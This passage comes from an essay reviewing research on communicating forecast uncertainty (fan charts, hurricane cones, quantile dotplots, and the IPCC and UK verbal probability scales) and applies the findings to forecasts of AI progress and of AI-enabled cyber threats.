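If the group's expectation for the next period rose by one point and nothing else changed, inflation would immediately rise by 1.54 points. A participant in a group therefore had a strong reason to copy the central bank's forecast if the others were likely to do the same. In the other sessions, each participant was the only forecaster in the economy.

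Rholes and Petersen counted a participant as using the bank's forecast if the participant's own forecast was within 0.05 percentage points of it. In the groups, adding the band reduced the share who used the one-period forecast from 41% to 34%, though this drop was only marginally significant. The share who used the two-period forecast fell from 31% to 23%. Participants also predicted the size of their own errors, as a measure of their uncertainty. The band raised the predicted error from 0.17 to 0.30 percentage points for the next period and from 0.21 to 0.35 for the one after.

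The authors conclude that density forecasts weaken the benefits of a point forecast, which is reasonable if the aim is to make everyone follow the bank. Density forecasts look better if the aim is to give people a realistic idea of how uncertain the future is. Groups that saw the band as well as the point forecast were slightly less accurate, but they estimated their own errors much better. They expected one-period errors of 0.30 points and made errors of 0.34, while groups that saw only the point forecast expected errors of about 0.17 and made errors of 0.31.

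### A survey of Canadian households

The experiments described so far measured beliefs within a single session. For *The Effect of Inflation Uncertainty on Household Expectations and Spending*, Kostyshyna and Petersen (2024) surveyed 5,082 Canadian households in spring 2020 and contacted them again six months later. They randomly divided the households into eight groups of about 635, none of which saw a chart. One group read that the Bank of Canada was forecasting inflation of around 2% over the next year. Another read the same sentence and was also told that there was a 90% chance of inflation between 1.4% and 2.6%. Other groups read about past inflation, the bank's target or professional forecasts, and a control group received no information.

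Households that read the interval were just as likely to adopt the central figure. About 37% of them gave exactly 2% as their own forecast, compared with about 36% of those who read only the plain forecast. The interval did make the forecast somewhat more persuasive when households assigned probabilities to possible inflation rates. Those who had seen it put nearly three percentage points more probability on the range from 0% to 4%. Their single best guesses moved slightly further towards the bank's forecast, but that difference was not statistically significant.

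After six months, the plain figure had a larger effect than the interval. Relative to their original answers, households that had read the plain figure still expected inflation to be 0.56 points lower than the control group did. For households that had read the interval, the difference was 0.24 points and no longer statistically significant. The effect of adding a range appears to depend on education. Across all the kinds of information tested both with and without a range, people with at most a high-school education had later expectations about 1.3 points higher if they had seen the range. Among university graduates, the range made almost no difference. Young people also retained the plain figures better.

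The survey company also recorded what the households bought. Over the three months after the survey, households that had received a range spent about 4% more in total than those that had received a single figure. Ranges can evidently affect decisions, but it isn't clear how they did so here, since they had not significantly changed people's average uncertainty.

### Why the studies disagree

The band made people more uncertain in the British and laboratory experiments but not, on average, in Canada, most likely because the participants differed in how uncertain they were to begin with. Before receiving any information, the Canadian households expected inflation of 7.9% on average, and the middle half of a typical household's probability distribution spanned 6.6 percentage points. A 90% interval of 1.2 points would have seemed very precise to most of them. The British participants gave ranges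 of about one point, which were narrower than a 90% band.

Kostyshyna and Petersen found both effects in their sample. Adding the interval increased uncertainty by about 0.37 points among households that had been almost certain about inflation. The estimated increase was smaller for households with more initial uncertainty, and became a decrease when the middle half of a household's probability covered about 1.5 points. An interval seems to move people's uncertainty towards the width the forecaster gives, so the same interval can make some readers more confident and others less confident.

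The laboratory results also depend on what participants thought other people would do. In a group, a band around the forecast might make people doubt that the others would follow it, and so reasonably expect larger errors. Participants who forecast alone had no such worry, and the band raised their uncertainty by only 0.04 to 0.05 points, which was not statistically significant. But they too became less likely to copy the bank's forecast, with the share falling from 38% to 25% for the next period. Doubts about what others would do may therefore explain much of the added uncertainty, but they do not explain the drop in copying.

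Counting only exact matches as copying makes some of the disagreement look larger than it is. In Canada, 15% of households gave exactly the professionals' average forecast of 1.7% when the range of forecasts was not shown, and 8% did when it was. The share within half a point of that average stayed at about 42%. The laboratory band also reduced exact copying, but people's errors grew by only about 0.03 points. Adding a range therefore did little to move people away from the central figure, even where fewer repeated it exactly. In Canada, though, fewer than half of households were close to that figure with or without the range.

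### What carries over to AI forecasts

When a forecast has a central figure, adding a range will probably draw few readers away from that figure and widen their own ranges only a little. An AI forecast can therefore include a fan chart or an interval with little risk of hiding the median, but readers will probably still not take in most of the spread.

AI forecasts also have a far wider spread than the forecasts in any of these experiments. In the British study, a 90% band widened people's ranges by about an eighth. At that rate, someone who hears "4 years" and thinks of three to five would widen their range from two years to about two years and three months. Kokotajlo's 80% interval in Ord's essay covered more than two decades. There is no good reason to expect the same proportion for a band that wide. It might have a stronger effect because it is harder to overlook, and it might also lead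 people to dismiss the forecast as guesswork. None of the three studies tested a band wide enough to show either effect.

AI forecasters also have no target to defend, so they would usually show the range precisely to increase uncertainty, an effect that Rholes and Petersen count against density forecasts.

Another important difference from AI forecasts is feedback. The British participants saw twelve years of past forecasts beside the outcomes and then learned within minutes how the next forecast had turned out. A forecast of when AI will reach some milestone has no such track record, and the milestone arrives only once. Forecasts of yearly benchmark scores are closer to the experiment, since readers can compare each new score with the band. But nobody can guarantee that a 90% band for those scores will contain 90% of outcomes, whereas the researchers could guarantee this in their simulated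 economy.

The fan chart's protection after a bad miss may be the most useful result for AI forecasters, because Ord worries that the public will dismiss them if a well-known year passes without incident. But people in the experiment saw the fan chart only minutes before the forecast failed. Readers of an AI forecast would have to remember the range for years, and in the Canadian survey the plain figure had a more lasting effect.

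## Experiments that remove or weaken the central line

In the inflation experiments, people who saw a range also saw the central figure, and adding the range led few of them to abandon it. A forecaster who doesn't want readers to remember only one number could omit that number or make it less prominent. Researchers have tried this with forecasts of temperature, disease and hurricanes, and with statistical results. It can improve the ranges people estimate. But many readers work out a centre when the display doesn't mark one, and some don't realise that the display shows uncertainty at all.

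### Reading a range as a certainty

Joslyn and Savelli (2021), in *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users*, discuss evidence that people sometimes mistake a picture of uncertainty for a statement of what will happen. One of their examples is a forecast that gives an 80% chance of a daytime high between 38°F and 44°F. If a chart shows this as a bar with a number at each end, a reader can easily misread the forecast as deterministic, taking 44°F for the day's high and 38°F for the night's low.

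The mistake is understandable, because most weather forecasts give a high and a low. Readers who assume that the two temperatures mean this have little reason to check the legend. AI forecasts can be misread in a similar way. Someone who reads in Adamczewski's shortest summary that full automation is most likely to become feasible between 2048 and 2103 could take those dates as the start and end of a long transition.

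Ranges can still help people who understand them. In three experiments by Savelli and Joslyn, reported in *The Advantages of Predictive Interval Forecasts for Non‐Expert Users*, people estimated temperatures and decided whether to take precautions. Those who saw a range with a stated probability were more decisive, better at spotting unreliable forecasts, and expected a narrower range of outcomes than those who saw a single temperature. Evidently people who see only one temperature assume a range of their own, which can be wider than the forecaster's. They can base it on a lifetime of seeing weather forecasts turn out wrong. Readers of AI forecasts have no such experience, and the ranges they see cover decades, so a published range is more likely to widen their expectations than to narrow them.

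A range also leaves readers to imagine how the probability is spread inside it. *Public Understanding of Visual Representations of Uncertainty in Temperature Forecasts* (2015) reports that people judged the same relative position within a range differently depending on how wide the range was, and that the distribution they imagined was related to how good they were with numbers. Two readers may therefore take different forecasts from the same unmarked range.

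### Showing many forecasts instead of one

When several groups forecast the same thing, a chart can show their forecasts separately or summarise them. *Striking a Balance* compares eight chart designs that do this, using real forecasts of weekly COVID-19 deaths in the United States. The researchers took five dates from the pandemic, each with 24 to 44 forecasts for the following four weeks, and told participants only that the charts concerned "a type of disease".

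In the first experiment, 695 participants each saw one of seven designs. They clicked on the chart to give their best guess for the death count in four weeks, then clicked again to mark the top and bottom of the range they thought possible. After seeing the real outcome, they rated their surprise from 0 to 100. The averages below come from the study's statistical model, with distances in pixels on an image 767 pixels high. The fourth column compares the odds that a person's range contained the outcome with the same odds for people who saw every forecast.

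| Display | Error of best guess | Width of range | Odds of containing the outcome | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every forecast as a line | 93 | 159 | 1 | 47 |
| Eight selected forecasts | 78 | 164 | 1.4 | 38 |
| Merged paths, darker where more forecasts agree | 100 | 154 | 0.6 | 53 |
| Violin shapes showing the spread at each date | 97 | 125 | 0.4 | 58 |
| Density curves at each date | 103 | 134 | 0.4 | 58 |
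| One confidence band | 96 | 154 | 0.5 | 53 |
| Mean only | 97 | 90 | 0.2 | 57 |

People who saw only the mean made best guesses about as accurate as those of people who saw every forecast, but their ranges were 43% narrower and had about a sixth the odds of containing the outcome. Showing a single confidence band brought the width almost back to normal. Showing only a central line therefore harmed people's sense of the range, which a test that asked only for their best guess would have missed.

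The eight selected forecasts gave the best results. An algorithm sorted the forecasts into eight clusters by where they ended up after four weeks, and the chart showed one from each cluster. People's best guesses were about 16% closer to the outcome than when the chart showed every forecast, and surprise fell by nine points. Their ranges also contained the outcome more often, but this improvement was not statistically significant.

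Because the researchers had added this design seven weeks after the others, and the people who saw it were younger, the researchers ran a second experiment with 389 new participants. Surprise again fell by about nine points. The error in the best guess fell by about 11%, but this result was only just significant (p = 0.049, or 0.032 after the researchers excluded people who had failed a stricter attention check).

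The choice of dates probably favoured the selected forecasts. Most forecasts agreed closely with the outcome on only one of the five dates, and every design did well there. On the others, the outcome contrasted with the forecasts or was an outlier. The algorithm draws one line per cluster, whether the cluster contains one eccentric forecast or twenty forecasts, which pulls readers away from the majority. This is useful when the majority is wrong, but it misrepresents how the forecasts are divided. The experiment could not detect whether people had misunderstood the forecasts, because it scored them against the outcome.

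Readers can find a new centre even when a chart has no average line. In the chart with merged paths, those shared by many forecasts were darker, and one participant described using the upper and lower darkest lines to set the range. When the researchers removed the shading for the second experiment, the odds that a person's range contained the outcome were more than twice as high as for people who saw every forecast, partly because people gave ranges 27% wider. A fan chart is also darkest in the middle. That shading helped readers with probabilities in the Bank of England experiment, but it may encourage some to ignore the outer bands.

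Separate lines may also work because they lead more people to use the forecasts. When asked how they had chosen their range, 58% of those who saw every forecast mentioned using the forecasts, compared with 48% of those who saw the confidence band and 25% of those who saw only the mean. The rest gave vague answers or relied on something else, such as the history of the disease.

*Striking a Balance* recommends showing six to nine lines on a chart, because more than that overlap too much. The number comes from an earlier study in which Lace Padilla and colleagues tested displays of multiple COVID-19 forecasts. The AI Impacts survey exceeded that number and kept a central line, plotting a few dozen experts' curves behind an average. Eight curves chosen from across the range of opinion, with no average, would be closer to the design that did best. Nobody seems to have tested this on cumulative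 curves for an arrival date, which are harder to read than lines of weekly deaths.

### The same display with and without a mean

The designs in the COVID-19 study differ in many ways besides the central line. Kale, Kay and Hullman (2020), in *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions*, isolated the line's effect by testing four displays with and without the mean marked. The displays were an interval containing 95% of outcomes, a density curve, an animation whose frames each showed one possible outcome, and a quantile dotplot, which represents probability with countable dots. Participants recruited on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, estimated the size of an effect and made decisions based on it.

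Adding the mean made both estimates and decisions more biased. This is consistent with people discounting the uncertainty, for instance by judging an effect from the distance between two means without considering how much the outcomes around them overlapped. But Kale and colleagues describe these effects as small, so deleting the mean alone probably won't help much. They also found that the displays with the least biased estimates did not lead to the best decisions, so people who score well on a comprehension test may still act poorly on a forecast.

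Quantile dotplots suit forecasts of arrival dates. In a plot with 20 dots, each represents a 5% chance. For the Kokotajlo distribution in Ord's essay, six dots would fall before the end of the current presidential term, seven in the next term, two in the one after and five later. A reader could count the 13 dots before January 2033 and get a probability of 65%, close to the distribution's exact 63%. The plot doesn't mark any dot as the answer, though its tallest column would still attract attention.

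Fernandes, Walls and colleagues tested such displays with public transport and reported the result in the title of their 2018 paper, *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*. (A CDF is a cumulative curve.) Forecasts of buses and of AI milestones both concern an unknown arrival time, but passengers can learn from many buses. AI forecasters would also have to label each dot clearly as a share of the probability. In the dot plot that confused readers in the Bank of England experiment, each dot was instead one forecaster's most likely figure.

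### Economists with and without the estimates

Removing all the summary statistics had a much larger effect. In *Econometrics and decision making*, Soyer and Hogarth (2010) surveyed 257 academic economists about an imaginary activity, X, and its payoff. Each extra unit of X raised the payoff by about one unit on average, with a narrow 95% confidence interval of 0.936 to 1.067. Individual payoffs varied far more, with a standard deviation of 29 around the average.

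One question was how much X a person needs to be 95% sure of a positive payoff. The answer is roughly 47. In a bell curve, 5% of outcomes lie more than 1.645 standard deviations below the mean, and the standard deviation here is 29, so the expected payoff has to be about 1.645 × 29. Another question was how likely a person with one unit of X is to get a payoff above 0.936. The answer is 51%, because one unit makes almost no difference when payoffs vary this much.

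Some economists saw the usual table of statistics, some saw the table with a graph of all the data points, and the rest saw only the graph. Half of each group got a second version in which payoffs varied even more. The table shows the percentage of serious errors for each version.

| Information provided | Answered less than 10 units of X | Gave a probability above 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics only | 72% and 67% | 60% and 63% |
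| Statistics and graph | 61% and 41% | 63% and 49% |
| Graph only | 3% and 7% | 9% and 7% |

Most economists who had only the statistics confused uncertainty about the average effect with uncertainty about an individual outcome. Adding a graph helped somewhat, but about half still made the error. Those who had only the graph could see how scattered the payoffs were, and nearly all of them avoided it. The narrow band around the average curve in the AI Impacts graphs makes it easy to confuse the two in the same way.

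Removing the statistics took away the confidence interval and standard errors as well as the central estimate. Kale and colleagues found that the mean alone had only a small effect, so the misleading interval probably explains much of the economists' trouble. Selection may also have contributed. Soyer and Hogarth contacted 3,013 economists, and only 9% finished the survey. Among those who opened it, 40% of the graph-only group finished, compared with about 31% of the others. But the gap in results, roughly 50 percentage points, is probably too large for selection to explain all of it.

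The graph-only group took about six minutes, while the economists with only the statistics took about eleven. Many people in the graph-only group, including some of the most accurate, complained that they could not answer without the estimates. Because of these complaints, Soyer and Hogarth rejected the graph-only format as impractical. They recommended publishing both the graph and the statistics, even though that had worked poorly, and adding an online tool that lets readers simulate outcomes.

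### The hurricane cone

The best-known case of people taking a central line too seriously is the hurricane forecast map in the United States. In 2002 the National Hurricane Center began publishing a map with a black line for the predicted path of a storm's centre and a white cone around it. To make the cone, forecasters draw a circle around each predicted position, large enough to contain about two-thirds of past errors, and join the outer edges. About one storm in three therefore leaves the cone. The cone shows only where the centre may go, and dangerous winds and floods can extend well outside it.

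In August 2004, the central line of the forecast for Hurricane Charley ran through Tampa Bay for more than a day. Less than two hours before landfall, the National Hurricane Center moved the line about 100 miles south. The storm devastated Charlotte County, which had been inside the forecast cone for four days. *Misinterpretations of the "Cone of Uncertainty" in Florida* (Broad, Leiserowitz and colleagues, 2007) reports that in the coastal areas most at risk, 53% of residents around Tampa Bay evacuated, compared with 31% in southwest Florida, where the storm struck. About half of the southwestern residents who stayed said they would have left if Charley had appeared to be heading straight for them.

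*Cone of Uncertainty* (2019), a research review for NOAA, describes interviews with about 100 people in the area that Hurricane Charley hit. More than 90% said they had heard that the storm would strike Tampa and realised too late that it could affect them. Neither source shows what would have happened without the line. Official orders, housing and past experience also affect whether people evacuate, and Broad and colleagues warn that the evidence doesn't prove the map was the deciding factor.

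The Center then asked the public to choose between the original map, one with dots but no line, and one with a series of circles. Of 962 responses, 540 favoured the original, 201 the circles and 121 the dots. One person complained of having "mentally connected the dots and made a track in my mind". The respondents chose to take part and may have followed hurricane forecasts more closely than most people do, so the vote is weak evidence about the general public.

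The Center made the line optional in 2007 and hid it by default from 2009. According to NOAA, an official assessment of Hurricane Matthew in 2016 found that the public and the weather service's partners were still focusing on the "skinny black line". Some broadcasters make their own versions of the map, so hiding the line on the official website does not hide it from viewers.

Experiments give less reason to think that the central line makes people ignore other outcomes. Wu, Lindell and colleagues (2014), in *Effects of Track and Threat Information on Judgments of Hurricane Strike Probability*, showed 162 students imaginary hurricanes in the Gulf of Mexico with a line, a cone or both. The students estimated the probability of landfall in each of eight directions. There was no appreciable difference between the three displays. Even students who saw only the cone gave the highest probability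 to the direction of the forecast track, and those who saw only the line still did not rule out the other directions.

For another experiment, described in *Dynamic Simulation as an Approach to Understanding Hurricane Risk Response*, Meyer, Broad and colleagues (2013) built a virtual living room in which participants followed an approaching storm through television, newspapers and neighbours' opinions. NOAA reports that people who saw maps with the central line prepared more than those who saw only cones, even if they lived far from the predicted path. Perhaps a line makes the threat seem more real. Hurricane forecasters want people to prepare, so these results make a simple ban on central lines hard to justify, although more preparation doesn't prove better understanding.

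Some people also misread the cone deterministically, taking its widening over time to mean that the storm is growing. In *Effects of ensemble and summary displays on interpretations of geospatial uncertainty data*, Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr (2017) found this kind of error more often with the cone than with a map of many possible tracks. But the separate tracks caused another error, because people judged a place differently if one of the lines happened to cross it. Witt, Clegg and colleagues found that, compared with the cone, a moving display of many tracks made people more willing to evacuate places far from the most likely path but less willing to evacuate those in the centre, where the danger was greatest. Drawing attention to a forecast's less likely outcomes by playing down the most likely one could similarly make people less willing to act on the most likely one.

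### What removing the line costs

Readers may trust a display less when it has no clear centre. In Padilla and colleagues' earlier COVID-19 study, people trusted confidence intervals, and charts that showed no uncertainty, more than multiple forecasts. Later evidence is mixed. In the first experiment in *Striking a Balance*, violin shapes ranked highest for trust and the chart of every forecast lowest, but most of the differences were not significant. In the second experiment, the violin shapes lost their advantage, and the merged paths without shading improved people's ranges but scored about a third of a point lower for trustworthiness on a seven-point scale.

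The researchers suggest that being less surprised by the outcome may help build trust in the long run, though they did not follow participants long enough to test this. Another option is to let readers choose how much uncertainty to display. In *Interaction Modulates Visual Interpretation and Trust in Uncertainty Visualizations*, people who had well-designed controls of this kind trusted the humidity forecasts more.

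Without a central line, readers of AI forecasts might misjudge the centre, which could be a worse problem than lost trust. Wu's students lost nothing by estimating the centre of a hurricane cone themselves, because the forecast track runs down the middle. But the distribution of arrival dates in Ord's essay is skewed. A reader who saw only the ends of Kokotajlo's 80% interval, 2027 and some point after 2050, and took the midpoint would get about 2039 or later, well after his median of 2030.

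The size of this error depends on which dates the forecaster publishes. The midpoint of Adamczewski's pair, 2048 and 2103, falls between 2075 and 2076, close to his combined median of 2073. Before publishing a range without a median, a forecaster can compare the midpoint with the median. If they are far apart, the forecaster can prevent the error by also publishing the median or the probability for a date in between.

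## Calibrated verbal scales and the experiments on them

A forecaster who has room for only a sentence can use a calibrated verbal scale, a fixed list of phrases that each stand for a range of probabilities. Climate scientists and intelligence analysts have such lists. Readers who know the list can turn "likely" back into a range of probabilities, and even those who don't know it have no single figure to repeat. But a word can reduce a forecast as much as a number can, and most readers don't know the list.

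### The IPCC's two scales

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses climate research for the world's governments. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, told its authors to use these terms for the probability of an outcome:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
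| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |

Authors could also use "extremely likely" (95–100%), "more likely than not" (above 50%) and "extremely unlikely" (0–5%). Most of the ranges overlap, and their boundaries are deliberately fuzzy. An outcome with a 97% probability is "likely", "very likely" and "extremely likely" at once, so an author who writes "likely" rules out only probabilities below about two-thirds.

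A separate scale describes how well founded a finding is. Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high, then combine the two ratings into a level of confidence from "very low" to "very high". Confidence is not a probability. A forecaster might give a 50% chance both to a fair coin landing heads and to AI reaching some milestone by 2035, but have very high confidence in the first figure and very little in the second.

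In their guidance, Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer that authors who know enough publish the full probability distribution, or a range such as 90–95%, instead of likelihood terms. The distribution can come from a formal survey of experts, but the authors should have high or very high confidence in it. The AI Impacts survey would probably not meet that standard, given how much the wording of its questions changed the answers.

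Where evidence is limited and agreement is low, authors should say so and give no likelihood. An author who applied this rule strictly to the arrival of human-level AI might publish only "limited evidence, low agreement". That would be honest, but nobody could plan with it, and Ord could not have used it to decide whether to write his book.

The guidance also forbids using "about as likely as not" to mean that nobody knows. The AI Futures Project's November forecast of a 35–65% chance before 2028 fits the phrase almost exactly, but a reader could easily misread the phrase in that way.

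### The British yardstick and its use for AI

British intelligence analysts have their own scale, the probability yardstick, set out in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). The National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, applied it to AI in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (May 2025). The table pairs each term with a judgement from that assessment.

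| Term | Probability | Judgement about the period to 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | above 0% to about 5% | Everyone has access to AI for cyber defence |
| Highly unlikely | about 10–20% | (none) |
| Unlikely | about 25–35% | Fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks |
| Realistic possibility | about 40% to just under 50% | Critical systems become more vulnerable to advanced attackers, if defences lag or stay the same |
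| Likely or probable | about 55–75% | Technical surprise |
| Highly likely | about 80–90% | Criminals make more use of AI |
| Almost certain | about 95% to just under 100% | Attackers get better at exploiting known vulnerabilities |

These bands do not overlap, so "likely" has an upper limit as well as a lower one. There are gaps between the bands, but an analyst who estimates in steps of five percentage points has a term for every value from 5% to 95% except 50%.

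The UK government prefers words because most intelligence judgements do not rest on quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% would look more precise than it is. The yardstick is also meant to stop analysts from writing that something "might" happen, which does not commit them to any particular likelihood. Under the government's analytical standards, analysts have to explain any probability wording that is not on the yardstick.

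Like the IPCC, the analysts rate their confidence separately, as high, moderate or low. They base the rating on the information they have, how rigorously they examined it, and how complex and changeable the subject is. They can also use the rating to warn readers that a judgement may change, which would be useful beside AI forecasts as changeable as Kokotajlo's.

The NCSC applies the yardstick inconsistently in its 2025 assessment. It gives universal access to AI defences a remote chance and infers that a divide between protected and vulnerable systems is almost certain, which is consistent because the two bands mirror each other. Elsewhere it drops the uncertainty. It calls fully automated advanced attacks "unlikely" by 2027, which on the yardstick is a chance of roughly one in four to one in three, but the next sentence states without qualification that "Skilled cyber actors will need to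 remain in the loop".

Forecasts often describe the event more vaguely than its probability, which makes them hard to check even when the probability word is calibrated. The assessment rates it "almost certain" that AI will make elements of cyber intrusion more effective and efficient, but it doesn't define a measure of either, so it is hard to see what outcome would fall in the remaining 5%. NCSC analysts had used the same term in January 2024 for the judgement that AI would increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks over two years.

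### One phrase in four versions

In November 2026 the NCSC judged it "highly likely" that there would be a ransomware attack involving AI-powered malware on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028. On the yardstick that means about 80–90%, leaving a chance of 10–20% that no such attack happens. News editors handled the phrase in several ways:

- The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*, a Reuters story, kept "highly likely" in the text. An AI-generated summary above the story called the ransomware "possible".
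- ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026) had "likely to face" in its summary, which is one band lower on the yardstick.
- Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure* quoted the phrase and also paraphrased it as "strongly expected".

"Must expect" can be read as advice to prepare, which is sound at 80%, but "will face" is a prediction that leaves out the chance that nothing happens. Neither the Straits Times nor Infosecurity Magazine printed the range. So the verbal scale stopped people from quoting a falsely precise percentage, but one headline still dropped the forecast's uncertainty, and the AI-generated summary made the forecast much weaker.

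When forecasts of different events use the same verbal scale, readers may also compare them as if they were about the same event. According to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, the NCSC had earlier assessed that attackers will "likely" use AI by 2028 to exploit old technology at scale across critical infrastructure. That judgement concerned exploitation on a large scale, while a single ransomware attack would make the later one true. A reader who missed this difference could wrongly conclude that the risk had since risen from 55–75% to 80–90%.

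### Describing a spread of dates in words

A likelihood term describes the probability of one stated event. "AI is likely to match the best human experts" needs a date to be useful, and even then it gives only one point on the cumulative curve. A forecaster needs several dated statements to show a spread. The next table gives such statements for the Kokotajlo distribution in Ord's essay, using the narrowest of the IPCC's seven main terms that fits and the nearest British term.

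| Date | Probability of arrival by then | IPCC term | British term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some point in 2027 | 10% | Very unlikely | Highly unlikely |
| January 2029 | 28% | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| 2030 | 50% | About as likely as not | none |
| January 2033 | 63% | About as likely as not | Likely |
| January 2037 | 76% | Likely | Likely |
| Some point after 2050 | 90% | Very likely | Highly likely |

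The words preserve the forecast's general shape, including the long wait at the end, but they are coarse. The IPCC's terms can't distinguish 2030 from January 2033, although 13 percentage points of probability lie between them. The British yardstick has no term for the median date, so a writer has to choose dates on either side of it. That is a small, presumably accidental, advantage for anyone trying not to publish a single year.

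A forecast that uses two probability phrases can still mislead. "Unlikely by January 2029 but likely by January 2033" is correct on the British scale, but a hurried reader could take it to mean that AI will arrive between those dates, when the forecast probability of that is only 35%.

The two institutions also use the same words differently. Adamczewski's summary of the AI Impacts survey calls a 20% chance "unlikely" and uses "probably" for an 80% chance. "Unlikely" fits the IPCC scale, but a British analyst would write "highly unlikely". "Probably" is too weak for the British yardstick, on which "probable" stops at about 75%. An AI forecaster who adopts one of these vocabularies therefore has to say which one, or print the numbers as Adamczewski does.

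### What readers take the phrases to mean

The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues tested whether people give the IPCC's terms their official meanings (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009, *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*). They asked 223 people to read sentences from the panel's 2007 report and estimate the intended probabilities. The estimates were regressive, meaning that they were closer to 50% than the panel intended. People gave "very likely" too low a probability and "very unlikely" too high a one, even when they had the official table to hand.

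The same three psychologists repeated the work with a national sample of Americans in *Effective communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (2012). People differed widely in how they read the same phrase, and the differences were related to their politics and their beliefs about climate change. Printing the numerical range beside each phrase brought people's estimates closer to one another and to the official ranges, and made the phrases easier to tell apart, regardless of the reader's views.

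In 2014, with Michael Smithson, they published *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, which covered more than 10,000 people in 24 countries and 17 languages. People again interpreted the phrases as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, but did so less when the numerical ranges were printed. Because the result held across so many languages, it probably does not depend on how Americans use the word "likely".

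Some of the pull may come from the scale itself. The official range for "very likely" ends at 100%, so a careless or confused answer can be far too low but hardly too high. Such answers lower the average even if many readers understood the phrase. An average of, say, 75% may therefore not describe what a typical reader thought, though the misreading can still do harm.

Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities: Very likely to be somewhat more confusing than numbers*, measured how often readers' interpretations of a phrase fell within its official range. They used the US intelligence agencies' scale, in which "very unlikely" means 5–20%, and randomly assigned 924 people to four formats. One group saw only the words. A second could click to see the table of ranges, and a third could see the range by moving the mouse over the phrase. The fourth saw the range in brackets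 in the sentence.

With words alone, 32% of interpretations matched the official meaning on average, compared with 66% when the range was given in brackets. The other two formats brought no substantial improvement, which suggests that few people look up a definition even when it is one click away. This matters for the NCSC's assessment, which explains the yardstick once near the top and then relies on the words. The yardstick defines "realistic possibility" as 40–50%, which few readers would guess.

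The improvement is large, but the test was easy. A person who has just read "5–20%" in brackets can give the intended probability by repeating a number from that range. Even so, a third of the interpretations fell outside the stated range.

*Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) compared words, numbers and a combination of the two in an experiment with 1,202 people. Numbers and the combined format both produced better agreement with the intended meaning than words did. The combined format had no advantage over numbers alone, so the improvement appears to come from the numeric range rather than the word. Mandel and Irwin concluded that verbal scales are an ineffective way to communicate probabilities, and questioned the advice to print both.

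These results should apply to AI better than those from the experiments on weather and inflation charts. Readers of an AI assessment, like the participants in these experiments, have to work out from a sentence about an unfamiliar risk how probable the author thinks it is. People also have strong prior opinions about AI, as they do about climate change, so a worried reader and a sceptical one may well take "unlikely" to mean different probabilities. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that readers may also adjust their interpretation of a likelihood term according to how serious they think the consequences would be. Readers might therefore interpret "unlikely" differently when it describes a catastrophe than when it describes a benchmark score.

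### Words, ranges and false precision

The defence of the British approach is that a number makes a rough judgement look like a calculation. If an analyst has a few reports and a hunch, "highly likely" describes the result more fairly than 83%. Adding the range does give people numbers to quote, but a journalist who wants a single figure from "highly likely (80–90%)" has to choose an end or work out the midpoint, and will probably notice that the analyst didn't supply it. This argument is plausible, and stronger than the case for words alone. The experiments above don't settle it, because they measured what people understood when they read a phrase. Testing it would require measuring what people repeat a week later.

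Forecasts given only in words make decisions harder. Ord needed his figure of 20% for early arrival to estimate the value of his book. Had he known only that early arrival was "unlikely" in the IPCC's sense, the book could have kept anything from 67% to 100% of its value. The British "highly unlikely" would have narrowed that to between 80% and 90%, which is probably good enough for deciding whether to write a book. A minister told only that fully automated cyber attacks are "unlikely" is worse off. Many people would prepare for a one-in-three risk but ignore one described as "unlikely", even though the same forecast could be described either way.

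Readers can easily miss that the range in "likely (55–75%)" comes from the dictionary and would be the same whether the analyst privately thought 57% or 73%. The AI Futures Project's 35–65%, by contrast, is a range the forecasters chose for that particular question. If an analyst's own range is narrower than the official band, publishing it gives readers more information without adding length.

### Trust, and the effect of admitting low confidence

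Forecasters sometimes leave out uncertainty because they fear that admitting it will make people trust them less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments on whether it does, with 5,780 people in total, including a trial on the BBC News website. Participants saw figures on topics such as immigration and global warming, either alone, with a numerical range, or with a verbal statement that the figure was uncertain.

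People noticed the uncertainty in both forms, but their trust in the figures and in the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words. This is somewhat reassuring for AI forecasters, with two reservations. First, the verbal statements indicated that a figure could be somewhat higher or lower, but not by how much. A calibrated phrase gives more information, at least to a reader who knows the scale, and might reduce trust less. Second, the figures described the present or the past, where a range is usually narrow relative to the figure. An interval as wide as Kokotajlo's might reduce trust more.

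Both the IPCC and British intelligence add a confidence rating to the probability, and recent experiments suggest that people act on that rating. Fygenson, Padilla and Matzen (2026), in *Mixed Uncertainty in One View*, asked members of the public to play an electrical grid operator in an area with a high fire risk. Players saw charts of a wind forecast with a band around it and decided whether to cut the power before the wind passed 50 miles per hour. Some charts had a caption that described the forecasters' confidence as low or high, and others had no caption.

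Participants earned 5 cents for a correct decision, but cutting the power always cost them 2 cents, and leaving it on in a dangerous wind lost them 10. Cutting the power was therefore the better choice when the chance of a dangerous wind exceeded 35%. In the first experiment, with 296 participants, the low-confidence caption made people more likely to cut the power when the chance was 25%, and less likely when it was 50% or 75%. The high-confidence caption had little effect, except that it made people slightly more likely to cut the power when the chance was 95%. The results were broadly similar in a second experiment with 314 people.

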